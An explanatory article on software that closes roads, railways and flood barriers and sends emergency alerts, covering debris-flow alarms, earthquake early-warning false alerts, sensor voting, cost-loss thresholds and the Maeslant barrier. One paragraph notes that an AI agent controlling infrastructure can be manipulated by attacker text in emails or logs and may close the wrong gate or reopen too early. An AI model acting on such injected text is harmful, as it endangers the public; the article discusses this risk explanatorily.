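# Automated lockdown of public infrastructure: how software closes gates, roads and transit and sends emergency alerts, and what can go wrong

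## What it means for software to close public infrastructure

Software can close a road, stop a train or shut a flood gate with no person giving the order. On 5 August 2022 in Val Ferret, on the Italian side of Mont Blanc, a debris flow (a fast mixture of water, mud and rock) came down the Rochefort torrent towards the road to Courmayeur. Seismic sensors a few tens of metres above the bridge detected the vibration, and the software connected to them switched on two traffic lights, which stopped traffic in both directions. The flow reached the road about three minutes later, according to *Performance of the debris flow alarm system ALMOND-F on the Rochefort Torrent* (2023), a paper from the Italian research institute CNR IRPI. After years of controlled tests elsewhere, this was the first time the system had protected the public from a real event.

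"Closure" here means any action that seals, stops or restricts public infrastructure, such as shutting a gate, halting trains or locking a building. The trigger is the condition that makes the software order a closure or send an alert; at Rochefort it was a change in the strength of the seismic signal. A false closure is one the software orders when there is no danger, and a missed closure is a failure to close when there is. Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, warns that a system designed to minimise misses above all else is likely to produce frequent false alarms.

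A red light does nothing to the debris. It only keeps people out of the way, and Sättele, Bründl and Straub (2016), in *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards*, offer a way to measure how much that achieves. Sättele and colleagues write the risk to a person or object as a product of four terms: the probability of the hazard, the probability that the person or object is there at the time, its vulnerability, and its value. A road closure lowers the second term. If $R$ is the total risk without the system and $R_w$ the risk with it, the effectiveness is

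$$E = 1 - \frac{R_w}{R}$$

In an invented example, the lights keep nine in ten cars off the road whenever they come on. If they come on for every debris flow, $E$ is 0.9. If the software misses one flow in three, $E$ falls to 0.6. The formula leaves out the money and time that false closures waste, but false closures can still reduce $E$, because drivers who have met many false alarms may ignore the next one.

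### From sensor to reopening

A closure runs through a chain of steps, and any of them can fail while the others work.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing or forecast | Ground motion, water level, rainfall, weather data | A measurement or a prediction |
| Decision rule | The measurement or prediction | An order to close, or no order |
| Command | The order | A signal to lights, motors or brakes |
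| Physical movement | The signal, and power | A shut gate, a red light, a slowing train |
| Warning to people nearby | The order, or news of the closure | Sirens, horns, text messages |
| Override | A person's view of the situation | A stopped, reversed or replaced action |
| Reopening | Inspections and fresh readings | An all clear and a system ready for the next event |

BART, the rail network of the San Francisco Bay Area, slows its trains automatically during earthquakes but relies on people to restore normal service. BART's *Earthquake Safety* describes two servers that receive data from more than a hundred seismic stations, each of which reports once a second. If the calculated intensity exceeds IV on the Modified Mercalli scale, which grades how strongly the ground shakes at a given place, the server signals trains to slow down. Control centre staff then check the intensity of the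 quake and any reports of damage, while train operators move at reduced speed and look over the track. BART says normal service resumes only after track inspections and an all clear.

The steps can overlap or happen out of order. In the Illgraben, a Swiss catchment prone to debris flows, geophones measure ground vibration and radar devices measure flow depth at the river bed. When their readings cross set thresholds, one automated call activates sirens and red lights at three alarm stations, so the closure and the warning happen together. The system operators receive a message at the same time. A person may use an override at any point after that, or even before the gate moves.

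Reopening can also depend on repairing the alarm system itself. On 23 August 2017 about 3 million cubic metres of rock broke off Pizzo Cengalo, in the Swiss Alps, and turned into a debris flow that reached the village of Bondo. Geopraevent's *Rock avalanche and debris flow alarm system Bondo* reports that the alarm system, installed in 2013 and never triggered before, closed the roads automatically, but the flow damaged the station that had detected it. More debris was likely to follow, and crews had to clear the catch basin around the clock, so the firm repaired and extended the station two days later. Geopraevent built the system, so its account is hardly neutral, but Swissinfo's *Landslide sweeps through Swiss village of Bondo* also reported that an automatic alarm had alerted the residents, and that a hundred people left their homes. The rockfall also hit eight hikers in the upper valley,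 far from the road signals, who were missing the next day.

Who ends a closure is a separate design choice from who starts it. At Carrera creek, another Geoprevent site, authorised users can reset the alarm after an event from a control page that also shows the state of the traffic signals, according to the firm's *Debris flow alarm system Carrera creek*. CNR IRPI's *ALMOND-F, an ALarm and MONitoring system for Debris-Flows* mentions that the developers of the Rochefort system have tested an algorithm that signals the end of the alarm.

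### Approval, veto and full delegation

Engineers can give software more or less freedom to act on its own, and three arrangements matter most for closures.

- Prior approval: the software proposes an action and cannot act until a person agrees. A control program might ask an operator to confirm a road closure, and the road stays open until the operator does.
- Veto window: a person has a fixed time to cancel an action that the software will otherwise carry out. A tunnel's control program might announce that the barriers will drop in sixty seconds, and drop them unless the operator presses cancel.
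- Full delegation: the software decides and acts without waiting for anyone, as at Rochefort.

Prior approval and a veto window can look alike on an operator's screen. But if the operator has left the desk, software that needs prior approval will leave the road open, while software that only gives the operator time to veto will close it when that time runs out.

People can still override a fully automated system. The Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam closes fully automatically, but a team stands by to intervene, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Maeslant Barrier*. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a conceptual paper on AI in critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) draw a crucial distinction between systems that a person supervises and can interrupt and those that need a person's approval to act. They recommend full automation for low-risk or time-critical tasks and human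 approval for high-consequence ones. This advice is hard to apply to closures because many are both time-critical and high-consequence. It fits reopening better because there is usually time to get approval.

BART has moved a long way along this range. Accelerometers beside its tracks used to ring a bell in the control centre when shaking passed a threshold, and supervisors then decided whether to radio the train operators and tell them to brake, according to Mass Transit's *BART Teams with UC Berkeley to Adopt Earthquake Early Warning System*. The software had even less control than it does under prior approval, because it only rang a bell and an operator still had to apply the brakes. Later BART made braking automatic, triggered first by its own sensors and then, from August 2012, by early warnings from the wider seismic network. BART quotes the seismologist Richard Allen, whose laboratory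 helped develop those warnings, as saying that the railway was the first of the several groups then receiving them to automate its response.

The idea of grading automation is much older. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a scale of levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without regard for the human. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and that he and Verplank never intended it as a design guide. People have often criticised the scale for failing to serve as one.

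*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that can be automated into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level. On the paper's ten-point version of the scale, the computer needs a human's approval before acting at level 5, and gives the human a limited time to veto the action at level 6. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting, and the levels differ in what it tells the human afterwards. BART's old bell automated the gathering of information and a little of the analysis, while people still chose what to do and did the braking.

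### Rules, trained models and agents

The degree of delegation determines whether a person must agree to the software's decision. How that decision goes wrong depends largely on the kind of software that makes it.

A fixed rule compares a measurement with a number that an engineer has chosen. Fixed rules trigger the closures at Illgraben and BART, and most others on public record. The same reading always produces the same result, so investigators can usually reconstruct why a rule fired or failed to fire. Besides broken sensors, the main weakness of a fixed rule is that its measurement may be a poor indicator of the danger. *Debris flow warning system (SALT)* describes a system that CREALP, an Alpine research centre in the Swiss canton of Valais, tested in the summer of 2023. The system relied on one threshold for rainfall intensity. It correctly predicted around 35% of debris flows, missed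 the rest, and issued some false alarms. According to CREALP, this was because the sites differ in their terrain and rain is only one of the things that set off a flow.

A trained classifier or forecast model derives its rule from past examples and can use many variables at once. Some forecast models calculate from physical equations instead, and their errors come from bad inputs and simplifications in the equations. CREALP plans a machine learning model for its next phase. Trained models are least reliable on cases unlike their examples. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that reliance on historical data limits how well AI handles novel situations, where a system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. This problem is worse than usual for closures because the events that call for them are rare. The developers of the Rochefort system had four debris flows for calibrating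 their algorithm. Four events may be enough to set one or two thresholds but are very few for training a model with thousands of adjustable parameters. When a model of that size misses a flow, an engineer may find no single faulty number to correct.

An AI agent is a system built on a general-purpose AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A threshold or classifier makes a decision that an engineer defined in advance, typically whether to close a particular road now. An agent may have several tools and can use them in any order, so it can make errors that nobody listed, such as closing the wrong gate or reopening the right one too early. Its output can vary between runs on the same input. Text that it reads while working, such as an email or a maintenance log, can also change what it does, so an attacker can use that text to manipulate it, which is not possible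 with a water-level threshold.

One remedy is to surround the less predictable software with simpler software. Sharma and Pursiainen point to a 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC that covers non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. For example, a fixed interlock could keep a flood gate shut while the water outside is high, whatever command an agent sends. Like any fixed rule, the interlock would also hold the gate shut on a false reading.

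### The safe state

Designers have to decide in advance what equipment will do when a sensor breaks, a cable snaps or the power fails. The safe state is the condition a system enters when it detects a fault. For a railway, this commonly means that all trains stop. An electric door lock's safe state may be unlocked or locked, depending on whether the designer is more concerned with letting people out or keeping intruders from getting in.

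Closing is often the cautious choice, but a sealed gate can trap people and a stopped train can strand them in a tunnel or on a viaduct. Several protective actions in earthquakes involve opening something. The US Geological Survey lists stopping lifts at the nearest floor and opening their doors. According to Streetsblog SF's *Is BART Ready for the Big One* (2016), fire stations can open their garage doors automatically before the shaking arrives, because the doors often jam in a quake. These actions respond to a hazard, whereas a safe state responds to a fault, but in both cases the designer has to consider where people will be when the equipment stops moving.

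According to the paper on the 2022 event at Rochefort, other active debris channels in the same valley may limit the use of an alarm built for a single site. One reason is that cars queuing at a red light could be standing below the next channel. The lights also have no obviously safe state when a sensor cable breaks. If they turn red, the valley's road is closed until somebody mends the cable, and if they stay dark, drivers cross the bridge wrongly believing that the system is monitoring it. The FAA standard requires that people can take manual control and keep operations safe when automation fails, which at a mountain bridge means having somebody close enough to come and direct traffic.

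### What delegation gains and what it gives up

Full delegation removes human delay and some human error, such as an operator not hearing the bell or hesitating over what it means. But no person checks the evidence before the closure happens.

How much the delay matters depends on the lead time, the interval between the first usable sign of danger and the danger itself. According to the USGS, earthquake warnings give several seconds, or up to a minute or two in favourable cases. A train at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 280 metres in ten seconds, so a short radio call could use up most of the warning time. Debris flows in the Illgraben allow 5 to 15 minutes. At Preonzo, also in Switzerland, instruments detected a rockslide days before about 300,000 cubic metres of rock came down in May 2012. Software had a smaller role there. Automated warnings went to experts, who analysed the slope's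 movement, estimated when it would fail and decided what to do, and evacuations followed.

Sättele and colleagues base their classification of warning systems on this difference. Fully automated "alarm systems" suit sudden events with short lead times, and partly automated "warning systems" suit events with precursors, where experts have time to consult models or reports from local observers. A system that triggers when a single sensor crosses a threshold has no second source to check against. Speed is therefore the best argument for letting software make the decision alone, and that argument weakens as the lead time grows.

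The successes at Rochefort and Bondo show that the software can act quickly. They are poor evidence of how much harm the missing check can cause, because each is a single event described mainly by the people who built the system. CNR IRPI reports "a very limited number of false alarms" in its earlier tests but gives no figure.

Bondo now uses both human decisions and automatic closures in the same valley. A radar scans the rock face of Pizzo Cengalo for tiny movements. Steinacher, Kuster and colleagues (2018) report in *The Pizzo Cengalo and Val Bondasca events* that they used it to predict a second rockfall a day ahead, to within a few hours. That leaves time for people to discuss an evacuation. The river sensors below give the village four minutes' warning from the upper station and two from the lower one, and they turn the traffic lights red without human approval.

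## How readings and forecasts become a decision to close

Whether software or a person closes the road, readings and forecasts have to be turned into a yes-or-no decision. The simplest rule compares one sensor's reading with one threshold. But lightning, a failing cable or a passing lorry can cause a sensor to signal danger when there is none. The usual remedy is to install several sensors and decide by a vote among their readings.

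### Voting between sensors

Suppose three sensors watch the same slope and the software closes the road when at least two of them report danger. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting. Let $p$ be the probability that a sensor triggers falsely in a given check, meaning that it reports danger when there is none. If the sensors err independently, exactly two of them trigger falsely with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, because there are three ways to pick the pair. All three do so with probability $p^3$. The probability of a false closure is the sum:

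$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

With $p = 0.01$ this comes to about 0.0003, so voting makes false closures more than thirty times rarer than a single sensor would.

By the same algebra, if each sensor misses a real danger with probability $q$, two-out-of-three voting misses it with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$. Other voting rules balance false and missed closures differently, as these figures for $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.05$ show.

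| Rule for closing | Probability of a false closure | Probability of a missed closure |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Two-out-of-three voting is common because it produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed events than a single sensor. It requires more hardware and, in a spread-out network, more time. The first waves of an earthquake travel through rock at roughly six kilometres a second, so a station 20 kilometres further from the source records them about three seconds later, and software that needs confirmation from that station has to wait until then.

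### Common-cause failure

The formula holds only if the sensors err independently. Sensors that share a power supply, data link or software do not, because one fault can make several of them fail together. This is called a common-cause failure.

Reliability engineers often estimate its effect by splitting each sensor's false triggers into a shared part and an independent part. Suppose a tenth of the false triggers have a cause that affects all three sensors at once. The shared part contributes $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$. The independent part, with $p$ reduced to 0.009, contributes about 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, four times the figure for fully independent sensors, and the shared cause accounts for roughly four-fifths of it.

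Adding more sensors of the same kind hardly helps, because it reduces the 0.00024 but not the 0.001 as long as they share a cable. Combining different kinds of sensor helps more. A lightning strike or a passing lorry is less likely to cause false readings in both a geophone and a radar gauge, the pairing used in the Illgraben, than in two geophones side by side.

### The ShakeAlert false alert of 4 December 2025

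ShakeAlert is the earthquake early warning system that the US Geological Survey operates for California, Oregon and Washington. It has nearly 1,700 stations in those states and also takes data from neighbouring states (Graff 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). The system sends an alert only after at least four sensors, about 20 kilometres apart, have triggered (FOX 5 DC, *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*).

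Just after eight in the morning on 4 December 2025, earthquake-warning software reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake 23 kilometres east of Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. An automatic summary from ShakeAlert (2025), compiled five minutes later, shows that the final message used data from five stations. It predicts moderate shaking in Carson City about seven seconds after the alert and light shaking in Reno after about twelve. The alert went out through the federal system for emergency messages to mobile phones, the MyShake app and the phones' own operating systems. Fang (2025) reports in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* that people received it as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles from the supposed source, and that the agency cancelled it several minutes later.

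In January, USGS explained that all five stations had contributed false readings (*New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery*, 2026). A communications malfunction between Reno and the system's processing centres corrupted the data from three stations. A fourth had a faulty seismometer. The fifth, in a town, triggered on local noise, which is common at urban stations but seldom strong enough to matter.

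So five votes came from only three separate faults. If each station triggers falsely in one check out of a hundred, independently of the others, four particular stations will do so together once in a hundred million checks. A communications fault that supplies three of the four votes makes four false votes far more likely, because only one more false trigger nearby is needed, and on 4 December there were two.

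Early accounts of the cause differed. In KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*, Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, said on the day of the alert that he suspected something out in the field, and called the alert the system's first "through and through" false one. A week later the director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory told Graff that a faulty power system at one station had played a part. A project scientist at Berkeley added that this station had caused data transmission problems. That fits the January account if the station also carried data from neighbouring stations, but neither source confirms this. The USGS describes its own analysis as preliminary.

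As a second safeguard, ShakeAlert's processing software is supposed to recognise and discard bad data, but the agency said these controls "proved insufficient in this case". Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five members of Congress from California, had asked in December what safeguards validate anomalous readings before an alert goes out. The January account confirms that such safeguards exist but does not describe them. It promises changes to how the software recognises false triggers, without giving up speed.

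Bad data passed through the filters of ordinary software in this case, and the published explanation does not mention a trained model malfunctioning. ShakeAlert combines two seismic algorithms with a third that uses satellite-positioning data, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026). The algorithms rely on seismological formulas and models of how faults rupture. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1303* may therefore mislead readers by cataloguing the case as a failure of an AI system.

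The same feed can also close water valves, according to University of Nevada, Reno's *Nevada Seismological Laboratory and US Geological Survey planning ShakeAlert earthquake warning program*, so a false alert needlessly triggers any valve or brake connected to it.

### One sensor in Tokyo Bay

Shortly after 5 p.m. on 1 August 2016, the Japan Meteorological Agency sent a false warning of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake in Tokyo Bay. The data came from a single seismometer east of Tokyo, according to Terra Daily's *False megaquake alert shakes Tokyo*. AP's *False alert of massive earthquake triggers panic* reports that an agency official thought lightning might have struck the instrument, and that some Tokyo train services shut down temporarily. It is unclear whether software or railway staff stopped the trains.

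Japan uses voting for public warnings, but not for every alert. *【速報】マグニチュード9.9（M9.9）緊急地震速報 千島列島 気象庁から取消通知（筆者は初めて見た）誤報か？* (秋山, 2026), a Japanese blog post on the Japan Meteorological Agency's rules, explains that a public warning needs at least two stations, to guard against things like lightning. The agency can also issue an alert based on one station, and it cancels the alert within seconds if no second station confirms it. The 2016 alert evidently went out under the single-station rule, since the agency had never cancelled a public warning before October 2026.

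In effect, this offers two rows of the table above to different users. Those who need every second can act on the single-station alert and accept more false alarms, while everyone else waits for the vote. The arrangement depends on the cancellation arriving in time, and in 2016 it did not reach some app operators in time. Users of one app, Yurekuru, got the alarm, while users of similar apps did not. Software that brakes a train on the first message has a related problem, because the brakes are already on when the cancellation comes.

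Requiring a second station to agree would have stopped the 2016 Tokyo alert, but that check could not have been relied on in Nevada, and a false warning had already passed Japan's two-station test three years before the Tokyo alert. On 8 August 2013, a fault at a coastal relay station put the wrong times on data from seabed seismometers. A processing error then turned the data into loud noise, which the system mistook for shaking. The actual earthquake had a magnitude of 2.3. Bullet trains between Odawara and Shin-Osaka halted for about ten minutes, according to City A.M.'s *False major earthquake alarm in Japan causes temporary panic* (2013). As 秋山 points out, a fault between the sensors and the software can corrupt data from several stations at once and so pass a two-station test.

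### When closing is worth its cost

Voting makes the evidence better, but somebody still has to choose how much evidence is enough. Decision theory has a simple rule for this.

Let $P$ be the probability that the danger is real, given everything the sensors have reported. Let $C$ be the cost of closing, including delays, lost trade and any risk to people whom the closure strands. Let $L$ be the loss that closing would avert if the danger is real. $L$ leaves out harm that happens anyway, such as damage to a bridge that the debris will hit whether or not there are cars on it. Closing costs $C$ for certain. Staying open costs $P \times L$ on average. Closing is therefore the cheaper choice when $C < P \times L$, or

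$$P > \frac{C}{L}$$

If closing a road costs 10,000 euros and would avert a loss of 2 million euros, the ratio of cost to loss, $C/L$, is 0.5%, and the software should close the road whenever the probability of danger is above 0.5%.

$P$ is hard to judge, and people tend to overestimate it. Suppose a detector catches 99% of dangers and triggers in only 1% of safe checks, and the danger is present in 1 of 10,000 checks. This last figure is the base rate, the frequency of the danger before anyone looks at a sensor. In a million checks there are 100 dangers, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also triggers in 1% of the 999,900 safe checks, or 9,999 times. Only 99 of the 10,098 triggers are real, so $P$ is about 1%, although the detector's accuracy might suggest 99%.

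In that case 99% of closures are false, but closing is still the right decision when $C/L$ is 0.5%. The next table gives the total loss over the million checks, in multiples of $C$, for two values of $L$.

| Policy | Closures | Dangers missed | Total loss if $L = 200C$ | Total loss if $L = 50C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never close | 0 | 100 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Close at every trigger | 10,098 | 1 | 10,298 | 10,148 |
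| Stay closed all the time | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Obeying the detector roughly halves the total loss when $L$ is 200 times $C$, but increases it when $L$ is only 50 times $C$. The number of false closures is the same in both cases, so the road's owner can't use that count alone to decide whether to switch the detector off.

Requiring two of three such detectors to agree before closing would catch nearly every danger and reduce false triggers to 0.03% of safe checks, so about a quarter of closures would respond to a real danger. If a tenth of each detector's false triggers came from a cause that affects all three (a common-cause failure), that share would drop to about 7%.

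The number of false closures also depends on how often the software checks. With one check an hour, a real danger would arise about every fourteen months, and the single detector would order a false closure about every four days. At one check a second, the rate at which readings reach BART's servers, it would order more than 800 false closures a day. Any rule that runs continuously needs a false-trigger rate far below 1% per check.

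The measured accuracy of a real system depends heavily on what counts as false. KQED reported that the team behind the MyShake app told the public the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019. Set against one alert for an earthquake that never happened, that makes over 99% of alerts real. *The Government's Earthquake Warning System Has a 30% Accuracy Rate* (Phelan, 2026) reports a much lower figure from a USGS study of how well a system can pick out earthquakes of magnitude 5.4 and above in the first four seconds. ShakeAlert's precision, the share of its positive calls that are correct, was 30%. A new method reached 79%. It measures strain in a fibre-optic cable and interprets the signal with a machine learning model trained on past Californian earthquakes.

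The two figures are compatible because one concerns whether there was an earthquake and the other whether it was a big one. Size matters more for a closure, since a train doesn't need to stop for a tremor that passengers won't notice. By the expected-loss rule, 30% is ample for an action that causes as little disruption as opening a firehouse door. A precision of 79% would matter for closures that cause nearly as much loss as they prevent. However, the researchers tested their method on cables between two towns in one very seismically active part of California, and it may do worse elsewhere.

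Operators already apply something like the rule when they set different thresholds for different uses of the same warning. According to Earthquake Warning California, the MyShake app alerts people to earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more where the predicted shaking is at least "weak", grade III on the Mercalli scale. The federal phone messages require magnitude 5.0 and "light" shaking, grade IV. BART slows its trains only above grade IV. An unnecessary alert barely inconveniences a phone's owner, so the app is designed to alert people even where they may feel little. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) reports that people in Oakland, Berkeley and Concord received alerts and felt almost nothing when a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck Mendocino County in June 2026.

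### Weaknesses of the rule

The inequality compares $C$ and $L$ without accounting for who bears them. Drivers and shopkeepers bear $C$ when a road closes, while $L$ falls on whoever would have been under the debris. On 30 July 2020, Japan's system overestimated a distant earthquake and warned Tokyo and 14 other prefectures, home to about half the country's population. Trains and subway lines in the capital halted for hours, according to BloombergQuint's *‘Overstated Magnitude’ Caused Quake Alert That Set Tokyo on Edge*, and nobody in Tokyo felt any shaking. The precaution placed a small burden on each of a great many commuters.

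The split matters most when the person who sets the threshold bears only part of the cost. Suppose a road operator pays the whole of $C$ but would suffer only a tenth of $L$, because insurers and victims carry the rest. Then the operator's own threshold is 5% instead of 0.5%, and in the worked example the road stays open when it ought to close. An operator who would take all the blame for a death but pay none of the drivers' costs has the opposite incentive, and will close at almost any hint of danger. Both operators have calculated correctly, so a regulator who wants a different result has to set the threshold or change who pays the costs.

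$L$ is also hard to know, because a debris flow might hit an empty bridge or a full coach. The right number to use is the average of the possible losses, but for rare events that average rests on guesswork, and the worked example is sensitive to it. With $P$ just under 1%, closing is worthwhile only if $L$ is more than about 102 times $C$. If someone estimates $L$ at 200 times $C$ and the true value is half that, the system is close to useless.

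The base rate is just as uncertain. If the danger is present in 1 of 30,000 checks instead of 1 in 10,000, $P$ falls to 0.33% and closing is no longer justified. It is hard to tell which of those two rates is right at a site with four recorded debris flows, such as Rochefort.

Timing affects $L$ too, because a closure that comes too late averts nothing. ShakeAlert's message on 4 December gave Carson City about seven seconds of warning. If the earthquake had been real, $L$ would have been zero for a gate there that takes twenty seconds to shut, whatever the probability of shaking.

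Finally, the rule applies to each closure separately, so it doesn't account for drivers who stop obeying after many false alarms. If only a fraction $h$ still obey the red light, closing averts $h \times L$. In the example with $L$ at 200 times $C$, closing stops being worthwhile once $h$ falls to about a half. A false closure therefore does more harm than the delay it causes, and a designer who expects many of them should include the lost obedience in $C$. This is less of a problem for a physical barrier than for a light or a siren.

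The people who run a system also change their behaviour after a false alert. Graff reports that after the Nevada alert they temporarily disconnected some of the state's stations from ShakeAlert to prevent a repeat. That was sensible while the cause was unknown, but until the stations came back, the system had fewer instruments to detect a real earthquake in Nevada and was a little more likely to miss one.

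### Acting on a forecast and acting on a measurement

A measurement shows what is already happening at the sensor, such as water reaching a certain height or debris passing a geophone. A forecast estimates what will happen later or somewhere else. Measurements go wrong mainly because of faulty instruments and communication links. Forecasts are subject to all of those errors as well as the model's own. They also give operators more time to act, which may be the only reason to use them.

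The difference changes where the threshold should be. In an invented example, a quay floods when the water passes 3.0 metres, and $C/L$ for the flood gate is 5%. Forecasts made some hours ahead have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of about 0.2 metres. If the forecast peak is 2.8 metres, the chance of flooding is still about 16%, so the gate should close even though the quay will probably stay dry. The probability reaches 5% at a forecast of about 2.67 metres, which is the right trigger. With a gauge at the gate that has an error of 2 centimetres, the gate could stay open until the reading reached 2.97 metres, if it could shut in time. Large barriers usually cannot, which is why the Maeslant barrier acts on predicted water levels.

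Forecasts usually improve as the event approaches, so the choice is often between closing now and waiting briefly for a better forecast. When an earthquake struck Sichuan on 24 August 2026, a warning network run by the Institute of Care-life, a laboratory in Chengdu, put the magnitude at 7.7 five seconds after the earthquake began. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 6.4 at the sixth second and 3.7 at the seventh. The official figure was 4.7. Two more seconds of data would have prevented the false alarm. That delay would have mattered little in this case, but it matters more when the source is close and the whole warning lasts five seconds.

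Seismometers trigger earthquake warnings, but the warnings are forecasts, so they can be badly wrong even when every instrument is working. Japan's system detects the faint first tremors, calculates the size of the earthquake and predicts the shaking to come. It issues a public warning when the predicted shaking reaches "5 lower" on the Japanese intensity scale, which runs to 7, according to *日本气象厅就错发紧急地震预警致歉* (李 and 陈, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

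On 16 October 2026, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck off Kamchatka at a depth of about 160 kilometres. The Japan Meteorological Agency's software placed it near the Kuril Islands, estimated its magnitude at 9.9 and predicted shaking at the top of the scale, according to AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026). The strongest shaking recorded in Japan was grade 1. Shinkansen trains stopped, according to the headline of 沈 (2026), *日史上首度！氣象廳地震警報烏龍 新幹線停駛、官房長官急趕官邸*. The agency withdrew the warning eight minutes after issuing it.

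News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* describes two software faults that investigators found. A programming defect let the system calculate the magnitude from one earthquake location and the expected shaking from another, although it should use the same location throughout. Human error during an update had also disabled a rule that excludes earthquakes far from the observing stations from the magnitude calculation.

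Seismic waves weaken with distance, so the software scales up the recorded wave according to how far away it estimates the source to be. The agency said its system had placed the source further from Japan than it was, which probably inflated the magnitude (李 and 陈, 2026, *错估震级9.9级 日本气象厅再开记者会解释*). If the shaking forecast had used the same location, the errors in magnitude and distance would have partly cancelled, because a larger earthquake further away shakes the ground about as much as a smaller one nearby. But the forecast used a closer location, so nothing offset the inflated magnitude.

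The agency added the disabled rule after the July 2020 case, in which it had used data from an island station more than 800 kilometres from the source. The rule restricted the calculation to stations within 700 kilometres. *緊急地震速報の過大予測、2020年の再発防止機能が働かず 気象庁が謝罪* (春夏冬, 2026) confirms that this was the safeguard that was not working in October 2026. A voting rule could not have replaced it, because all the stations feed the same program and a fault there would affect the data from every one of them.

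Measurements can show that a forecast was wrong after it has gone out. Less than two minutes after the warning, the blogger 秋山 saved an image of a public monitoring map. It showed that the predicted wavefront had reached northern Honshu, but the seismometers behind it were quiet. The agency cancelled the warning more than six minutes later. Software could have withdrawn it sooner by comparing the forecast with readings from stations the waves should already have passed, provided it could tell a quiet station from one that had stopped working.

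## Storm surge barriers and tsunami gates

An earthquake warning gives software a few seconds to act, while a storm surge forecast can give it most of a day. That would leave time for people to approve closing a surge barrier, but the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam closes without human approval. Its designers gave software full control because they expected people to make too many mistakes. In Iwate, on Japan's north-eastern coast, tsunami gates were automated because firefighters had died there in 2011 during work that included closing them.

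### How the Maeslant barrier closes

The Maeslant barrier stands in the Nieuwe Waterweg, the canal ships use to reach Rotterdam from the North Sea. It has two floating gates, each 210 metres wide and 22 metres high according to Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public works agency. They normally lie in docks on opposite banks so that ships can pass. Together with the smaller Hartel barrier nearby, they protect about two million people.

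A program called BOS (Dutch initials for "decision and support system") decides when to close the barrier. According to CGI, the firm that developed it, BOS takes readings from weather stations and buoys and recalculates the expected water levels every ten minutes. It orders a closure if it predicts more than 3.0 metres at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, measured from NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is close to mean sea level. The trigger is a fixed threshold applied to a forecast from physical models, and the published descriptions mention no machine learning.

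A decree in the Dutch government gazette, Staatscourant (1997), set the Rotterdam closure threshold. It also required a later review of how much the areas outside the dikes had flooded and how much closures had harmed the port. A higher threshold would increase flooding in those areas but reduce harm to the port.

The threshold also leaves room for forecasting errors. Mooyaart's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (2025), assumes that Rotterdam's dikes fail at about 3.6 metres and that forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The closure level of 3.0 metres is therefore three standard deviations below the level at which the dikes fail. If the errors are normally distributed, BOS would predict less than 3.0 metres for only about one in 700 surges that reached 3.6 metres. The margin also has to cover the rise in water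 behind the closed gates caused by river flow and wind.

BOS issues the orders, and two other control systems carry them out. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes their roles. BESW runs the pumps, valves and dock doors. It also instructs BESL, which controls the "locomobile", the machine that pushes a gate into the waterway and pulls it back. Each bank has its own BESW and BESL, but the southern BESW receives its commands through the northern one, so both gates depend on the northern system for their automatic orders.

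These controllers follow fixed rules. Rijkswaterstaat's *BESW 2030* (2025), a briefing for firms that might replace the system, gives the example of a rule that starts a pump when a switch detects a high water level. A closure and reopening go as follows:

1. BESW lets water into each dock until it is level with the canal, then opens the dock door. The software accepts that the door is open only when at least two switches report it.
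2. The gate floats like a ship, and the locomobile pushes it out into the canal.
3. BESW lets water into compartments inside the gate, keeping it horizontal as it sinks onto a concrete sill.
4. After the surge, pumps empty the compartments until the gate floats. The locomobile pulls it back into the dock, the door shuts, and pumps lower the water in the dock.

When the gate sinks, it should rest only lightly on the sill, so that it can rise again quickly if conditions change (Waasdorp, 2025, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure*, a master's thesis at Delft). BESW has to keep adjusting the water in the compartments to maintain this light contact.

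The Maeslant barrier needs its machinery to close, so if its locomobiles fail while the gates are in their docks, the canal stays open to the sea. The older Hollandsche IJssel barrier, completed in 1958, has gates that drop under their own weight without external power.

The procedure changes when the Rhine is high, because a closed barrier also holds back river water. According to Waasdorp, the threshold is a flow of 6,000 cubic metres a second at Lobith, where the river enters the Netherlands. At lower flows, the gates can close once the sea reaches 2 metres above NAP. At higher flows, BOS times the closure for slack water, the short pause when the tidal current reverses, which leaves more room behind the barrier for river water. During some storms, the gates have to float up to release river water and then sink again.

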